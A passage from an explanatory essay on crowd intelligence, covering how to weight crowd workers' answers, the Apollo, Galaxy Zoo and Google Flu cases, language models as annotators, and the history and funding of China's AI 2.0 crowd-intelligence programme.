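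Taking workers' error rates into account can change which answer is chosen. Suppose three workers choose between A and B, which are equally likely to be correct beforehand. One worker, who is right 90% of the time, says B. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, say A. A majority vote picks A. But the first worker's response is nine times as likely if the answer is B as if it is A (0.9 / 0.1). Each of the other responses is 1.5 times as likely if the answer is A (0.6 / 0.4), so together they favor A by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The odds are therefore 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, in favor of B, which gives B a probability of 80%.

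Multiplying 1.5 by 1.5 is valid only if the two workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose six such workers say A. Their combined weight is 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, which outweighs the good worker and makes A 56% likely. But if five of them copied the sixth, the six answers count as only one opinion, so the correct odds are 9 to 1.5 in favor of B, which is 86% likely. Copying does even more harm when the error rates are unknown, because workers who copy one another agree so often that the algorithm rates them as reliable.

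### Rumours after a hurricane

People on social media often repeat what they have read as if they had seen it. *Using Humans as Sensors*, by Wang, Amin and colleagues, extends expectation-maximisation to account for who might have heard a claim from whom. Their program, Apollo, looked at which Twitter users followed or retweeted one another. When a user made the same claim as someone they followed, Apollo gave the tweet less weight as evidence the more often the user had repeated that person before.

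The main test used 12,931 tweets about petrol supplies around New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Fewer than half of the observations in the raw data were true, but more than 90% of those that Apollo ranked highest were. Apollo did nearly 20% better than a version of the algorithm that treated all users as independent. The researchers could check 30 of the top claims about particular petrol stations against spotters' reports or card payments, and 29 were right. The independent version also missed two of five major news events, such as an emergency order limiting fuel sales, while Apollo found all five.

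The researchers graded 150 of the top-ranked claims for each method, so these figures do not measure how well Apollo judged tweets in general. They also counted as false every claim they could not confirm, which probably makes the results look worse than they were. Removing users who seemed to depend on others worked slightly worse than keeping them, because it also removed information. Plain vote-counting did reasonably well on the Sandy data, where the search terms had already removed most irrelevant tweets, but much worse on tweets from the 2011 unrest in Egypt. Wang and colleagues left deliberate deception for later work, so a group of accounts pretending to be strangers might still have fooled the program.

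### Galaxy Zoo and Google Flu Trends

On Galaxy Zoo, a citizen-science site, volunteers looked at telescope pictures and classified each galaxy by shape, for example as a spiral or a smooth ellipse. In seven months they made some 50 million classifications of about 900,000 galaxies, or about 55 per galaxy. The conditions were close to ideal for combining answers because each task took seconds, everyone classifying a given galaxy saw the same picture, and the volunteers worked separately, with little chance to copy each other.

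Even so, their errors were not fully independent. Volunteers reported more spirals turning anticlockwise than clockwise, and they did the same when the researchers showed them mirror images. The surplus therefore came from a bias among the volunteers, and adding more of them would not have removed it. The researchers could detect this bias only because they could test the crowd as a whole. Machines have since taken over most of the classification work. In 2023, Galaxy Zoo researchers used neural networks trained on volunteers' answers to describe 8.7 million galaxies.

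Google Flu Trends had a far larger crowd but failed. From 2008 it estimated the spread of influenza from people's Google searches. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), which Li and colleagues cite, reported that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point Google predicted more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that US health authorities recorded. A simple projection from the authorities' figures, even though they were weeks old, would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

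The people searching were not trying to report anything, and many did not have flu. A frightening news story could send millions of people to the search box at once, and Google's suggestions steered what they typed. Like the copied tweets, these are common causes that push everyone's "answers" in the same direction. Under Definition 1, the searchers would not count as an intelligent crowd, because they had no motive to take on the task. Comparing the two projects shows why motive matters. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers knew the question and tried to answer it, whereas Google had to guess what its users' searches meant.

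### Language models as workers

Platforms recruited human crowds for labelling because computers could not read or see well enough. Computers can now do much of this work well enough. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts for each. All the models except one older, weaker one agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less often.

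The three students were the paper's authors, and they had used a language model to help write the instructions, so the instructions may have suited models better than people. But the main findings held when they repeated the analysis on three studies with detailed instructions by the original researchers. Students, models and crowd workers also tended to disagree about the same texts, and clearer instructions reduced the disagreement. This is a problem for the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes that every item has a true answer and attributes disagreement to worker error. If a text can reasonably be read in two ways, a worker who picks the less popular reading has not made an error. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label every text and sending people the texts on which the models disagree.

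Crowd work can be expensive when much of it has to be discarded. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers, mostly because of inattention and poor quality, but still had to pay for it. This raised the cost per 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate than the crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

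Some crowd workers now use language models to do their work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switching between browser tabs. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as likely users of a language model. Neither figure is precise, because each group had only about 50 people and the researchers could not confirm who had used a model. But the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to sampling chance. The usual defences did not help much. Models can pass the simple questions that researchers insert to catch inattentive people, and blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

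How much this matters depends on what the organiser wants. In an opinion survey, a model's answer is useless because the researcher wanted to know what a person thought. In a labelling task, it may be better than the worker's own answer. But if six workers consult the same model, the platform pays for six opinions and gets only one independent opinion, as with the six copiers above. Wang and colleagues could see who followed whom on Twitter, but workers who privately ask the same model leave no such record, and expectation-maximisation will tend to give their answers more weight because they agree. Careful recruitment and test questions whose answers the organiser already knows now look more useful than refining the voting formula further.

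### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Language models have also drawn people away from unpaid crowds such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions to earn points and reputation. Li and colleagues cite a 2011 study which found that more than 90% of questions on the site got an answer, in a median time of 11 minutes; a language model now answers in seconds. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity on the site fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, where fewer people could use ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was less help. ChatGPT sped up a decline in new questions that had begun years earlier. By mid-2025, programmers were posting about as few questions a month as in the site's early days.

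The 2024 study found that the missing questions were not mostly repeats of old ones, whose loss would have mattered little. Beginners and experts had both cut back on posting, and the remaining posts were no better rated than before. Answers on Stack Overflow remain available to others with the same problem, and they were the source of much of what language models learned about programming. When someone gets an answer in a private chat instead, it helps only that person and adds nothing to the common knowledge that Pan considers essential to a crowd.

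## The national research programme and the concept's reception

Crowd intelligence became national policy through the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a body of elected engineers that advises the government. As Xiao recounts, the Academy approved a consulting project on a strategy for AI 2.0 in December 2015. The project team drafted a proposal for a national plan and a scheme for carrying out the research, and Pan published the central idea in 2016. The State Council issued its plan in July 2017. Pan's paper was therefore part of the preparation for a policy, which helps to explain why it lists many goals but defines few terms.

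Pan's five directions come first among the eight basic theories in the plan, and the State Council added advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. Pan then presented the government's plan under the AI 2.0 heading in *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (2018). In April 2018, the Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* included crowd intelligence among the theories and technologies that universities should study.

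### Tens of millions of participants

The State Council's requests for crowd intelligence fall under theory, key technology and platforms. (DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), uses "swarm", "mass", "collective", "crowd" and "group" intelligence.) The theory covers how to organise a crowd, how to motivate its members, how its abilities emerge and how it learns. Incentives should be "expressible and computable", meaning that someone can write them as an algorithm. The MIT balloon team's payment rule is one example.

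The list of technologies is longer, and researchers are to find ways for crowds to sense their surroundings, produce and share knowledge, evaluate contributions, and combine people with machines. Safety, which Pan mentioned without explanation in 2016, is listed as "self-preservation and mutual security", also unexplained. The platforms are to support shared knowledge, scientific services, automated software development and testing, software learning, group decisions and the sharing economy.

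The plan's most concrete aim is for the technology to support perception, cooperation and evolution "at a national, tens-of-millions scale". Perception on this scale was not new, since navigation apps in 2017 already gathered traffic data from more than ten million phones. But the phones' owners were not cooperating on anything, and it is hard to say what it would mean for ten million of them to evolve together. The plan has no deadline for this aim and doesn't specify whether the participants are people or devices. Its goals for the field are "important progress" by 2020 and "major breakthroughs" by 2030, with no test for either.

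Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council expects AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" in time to help keep society stable. In this very different use of a crowd, the people whose moods the state monitors have not taken on a task, just as Google Flu's searchers had not. The two uses came closer together in a 2024 strategy study, in which Wu and colleagues include models of public opinion among the applications of crowd intelligence in epidemics and suggest that officials could use them in decisions about guiding public emotion.

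### What the ministry asked researchers to do

The Ministry of Science and Technology funds much of the research through the Science and Technology Innovation 2030 programme. The programme's call *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018) had two tasks on crowd intelligence. The calls for 2020, 2021 and 2022, whose titles differ only in the year, list crowd intelligence as one of the programme's five directions, but their tasks are mostly about something narrower.

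| Call | Planned state funding | Tasks | Closest to crowd intelligence | Numerical target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 million yuan | 16 | How crowd intelligence emerges and how to compute it; how to stimulate and pool it | None |
| 2020 | 560 million yuan | 22 | Cooperation in unmanned swarms | At least 100 machines |
| 2021 | 534 million yuan | 21 | Training large groups of software agents | At least 1,000 agents |
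| 2022 | 472 million yuan | 16 | An online community for scientific computing, as part of a larger platform | At least 100,000 users |

The four calls total about 2.4 billion yuan, but the ministry did not publish a separate figure for crowd intelligence. If it had divided the 2018 money evenly among the tasks, the two on crowd intelligence would together have received about 109 million yuan. The actual figure could be quite different, because the number of projects per task varied. Applicants for many of the more practical tasks also had to provide funding of their own, often at least twice the state's contribution.

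The 2018 theory task is the closest to Pan's idea. Researchers were to study how large groups organise themselves in open and changing conditions, and which incentives work, so that a crowd's behaviour could be predicted and its goals steered. By 2020 the crowd was a swarm of machines, which had to combine at least three types of unmanned vehicle and let machines join or leave during a task. This applies Pan's idea of open membership to hardware. In 2021 the ministry wanted software agents that learn by trial and error, for uses such as traffic control and power grids.

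The human crowd reappeared in a 2022 call for projects, as one requirement of a platform for scientific computing. The platform's community was to have at least 100,000 users, pool a million data resources and help to solve 100 scientific tasks. This is useful work, but 100,000 users is only 1% of ten million. The same call, issued three months before the release of ChatGPT, offered to support up to eight projects on large models.

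The new tasks closest to crowd intelligence were increasingly about machines. These changes don't prove that the ministry had lost interest in human crowds. Projects ran for three to five years, so it didn't need to repeat the 2018 tasks while the winners were still working on them.

A 2021 task made Pan's "1 + 1 > 2" testable. Doctors, patients and AI agents were to discuss difficult cases together, with the agents presenting evidence for and against each treatment. In a blinded comparison, the mixed team had to score higher on average than a team made up only of doctors. This is a fair test of whether the AI helps the doctors. The ministry did not ask for a comparison with the AI alone, which would test whether the doctors help the AI and becomes more important as medical AI improves.

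### Trustie, GitLink and OpenI

The programme's ideas come closest to a working human crowd in software development. Trustie, a platform built by a group around Wang Huaimin at China's National University of Defense Technology, combines tools for writing and testing software with a place where outsiders can contribute. It is now GitLink, the China Computer Federation's open-source community, where users store code, report faults and propose changes, much as they do on GitHub.

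Trustie predates the 2017 plan. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 book chapter by Wang and others that describes it as a crowdsourcing platform. Trustie probably influenced the plan, since Wang went on to co-write the 2017 survey. The State Council's wish for platforms that automate software development and testing looks much like work already under way.

OpenI has a closer connection to the plan. An alliance of Chinese companies, universities and laboratories set it up to share AI research materials. It holds code, datasets and trained models, and gives users time on computers powerful enough to run the models. Access to these computers removes a serious obstacle to taking part, because a volunteer can fix a fault in ordinary software on a laptop but usually can't train a large model on one. In 2021 Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, used OpenI to release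 versions of PanGu-α, an early Chinese large language model. However, an organised team had trained the model, and the community received it after it was finished.

Large memberships don't guarantee many contributions. Wu and colleagues report that China had about 30% of the world's developers in 2022. Yet Chinese developers made up only an estimated 9.5% of the 213,982 people who had contributed to leading open-source projects over two years. Only two Chinese projects were among the world's top 50, at 17th and 26th, and both were tools for building the visible part of websites. In a 2023 comparison of companies, Microsoft led with 7,629 active projects. Alibaba, the highest-ranked Chinese company, had 2,635, and they were on average about a third as active as Microsoft's.

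China's position in open AI models is now much stronger than these figures indicate. As of late 2026, the best models that anyone can download come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed models. The government wants to build on this. The State Council's 2025 policy on spreading AI through the economy stresses open source, as CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) notes. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), from eight government bodies, sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, in CSET's translation.

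This success is only weak evidence for crowd intelligence. A company typically trains a model with its own staff and computers, then publishes it. Outsiders can adapt the model, and the thousands who make their own versions resemble a crowd, but they had little part in building the original. The older figures measured how many contributors Chinese software projects attracted, and good models are not evidence that this number has risen.

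### Groups without intelligence

Wu and colleagues cite the 2017 survey for their definition of crowd intelligence, but they replace its "autonomous individuals" with "agents", a word that explicitly covers both people and intelligent robots. They divide the field into four technical directions. Multi-agent decision-making concerns how cooperating or competing agents can reach good decisions. It is the theoretical basis for the other three, which are unmanned swarms (of drones, vehicles or boats), open-source software and federated learning.

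Open-source software is the only direction that centres on a human crowd, with machines assisting it. No direction is devoted to volunteers like EyeWire's players. The choice partly reflects the study's purpose of advising on industry, since ports, farms and delivery companies have more use for coordinated machines than for volunteers who map nerve cells.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the older research on groups of machines, which in their words produced groups without intelligence (群而不智). Engineers traditionally gave each drone or robot a few rules copied from birds or insects. Such a group is simple and reliable when its surroundings stay the same and it has only one job, but it copes badly when conditions change, tasks vary or the machines are of different kinds. Wu and colleagues propose letting machines learn how to cooperate, and eventually giving them the general abilities of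 large models.

The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy is incomplete. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2021) had already warned in *Evolution and Coordination of Intelligent Group Systems* that highly intelligent members can make a group either better or worse. They listed fragility and internal friction among the typical features of such systems. The 2026 experiments with teams of AI agents support their warning, since very capable models often did worse together than alone.

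Some of the benefits that Wu and colleagues expect also need better support. They write that crowd intelligence could cut average commuting times in large city clusters by 20–30% and raise transport capacity between cities by 30–50%, but they cite no trial or simulation for either figure. As with Pan's roadblock, any test would need to separate the effect of coordination from that of better vehicles and roads.

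### Xiao's four stages

Researchers close to the programme have done much of the work of developing Pan's idea. The Academy paid for the 2024 strategy study, and an Innovation 2030 grant supported Xiao's work. These researchers' acceptance of the AI 2.0 framework is therefore weak evidence that it is right. Their complaints deserve more attention, because they had little to gain by complaining.

Xiao's complaint is that the Chinese term joins two things that do not fit together. One is swarm intelligence in the sense of methods copied from animals, which Xiao calls CI 1.0 (for "collective intelligence"). An example is particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on birds looking for food. Each simulated bird has a position x and a velocity v, and remembers p, the best place it has found. It also knows g, the best place that any bird has found. At each step its new velocity is

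w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

Under this equation, every bird partly keeps its course, partly turns back towards its own best place and partly heads for the flock's best place. The weights w, c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the three, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers that add variety.

Xiao's CI 2.0, the stage that corresponds to Pan's idea, consists of human crowds on the internet. Xiao considers these crowds more intelligent than swarms but harder to explain. Wikipedia's editors, for example, behave in too many ways and for too many reasons for anyone to describe their behaviour in a single line. Xiao concludes that CI 2.0 did not grow naturally out of CI 1.0.

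Xiao connects the two with CI 1.5, in which researchers still copy animals but study how they cooperate and divide work instead of how they look for food. The final stage, CI 3.0, follows a proposal by Qian Xuesen, the engineer who led China's early missile programme, to combine the knowledge of many experts with data and computers. Xiao thinks large language models and big data could help achieve this.

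The distinction between swarms and crowds is useful because a method that works for one may be useless for the other. The numbering of the stages is less convincing because it suggests that each stage replaces the one before, yet engineers still use swarm methods because they are good at problems such as finding short routes. The stages are better understood as four kinds of group. Teams of AI agents are hard to place among these, since they are neither animals following a simple rule nor people with their own motives.

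Chinese researchers also disagree on where 群体智能 belongs in such a scheme. Chen and colleagues place it in the middle of three levels, above the intelligence of individuals and below an "overall intelligence" of large systems that combine people, machines and networks. Xiao uses the term as the name of the whole field.

### Kania and the military reading

The American analyst Elsa Kania saw China's interest in the subject mainly as preparation for drone warfare. Kania's *Swarms at War* (2017) describes two tests by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, which flew 67 small drones in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017. The drones coordinated without a central controller. Such swarms could overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences. Kania connected these tests to the coming national programme, "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", which was to include swarm intelligence, and expected the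 army to benefit from civilian research.

Kania's article appeared in the issue of *China Brief* dated 7 July 2017, and the State Council released the plan on 20 July, so Kania could not have been interpreting the published text. Kania relied on earlier reports about the plan and on military sources, and noted that Chinese writers used 群体智能 and 集群智能 somewhat interchangeably. The second term is more usual for groups of machines, so an analyst who followed drone research had good reason to connect the two.

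The plan, which Kania later helped to translate, supports only part of this reading. Its passages on crowd intelligence are about the internet, mass collaboration and shared knowledge, and it covers drones separately, under autonomous unmanned systems. But the State Council also wanted the army and civilians to share "all kinds of platforms", including those for crowd intelligence, so Kania was right to expect military use of the research.

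Kania's interpretation fits later developments much better. The 2020 call was for swarms that keep working under strong interference and changing communication links. Its stated uses were civilian, such as disaster relief and logistics, but an army needs the same abilities. Wu and colleagues made unmanned swarms one of their four directions and put reconnaissance first among the tasks swarms could transform.

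The number of drones in the air is a poor guide to how good China's military swarms are, because drones that follow pre-planned paths in a display need not coordinate with one another. Kania was already unsure about a private company's flight of 1,000 drones in 2017. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) still found significant investment in swarming but thought its sophistication difficult to evaluate.

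### The term in 2025 and 2026

The programme that grew out of the 2017 plan was still inviting applications in November 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025). A research guide on intelligent software, *面向人机物融合的智能化软件基础研究重大研究计划2025年度项目指南* (2025), also still uses 群智, the short form of the Chinese term for crowd intelligence, to mean both software development by crowds and an ability that should emerge within software that connects people, machines and physical objects.

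Chinese researchers and companies now also apply the term to groups of AI agents. Wu and colleagues did so in 2024, when they predicted that agents based on large language models would form human-like societies and that programming assistants would join open-source communities. In August 2026 Pu Zhiqiang, the founder of a robotics and AI company, used 群体智能 for teams of agents and robots at an event in Beijing, according to 36Kr's *2026世界机器人大会* (2026). 36Kr co-organised the event with Pu's company, so the article is evidence of how people in the industry use the term, not of how well the technology works. Pu's model was an ant colony that builds a bridge without a commander, which is closer to Xiao's CI 1.0 than to Pan's coordinator.

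National targets cover the use of AI agents in general and do not require agents to work together. The State Council's 2025 policy calls for new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chongqing adopted the 90% target in its own plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026).
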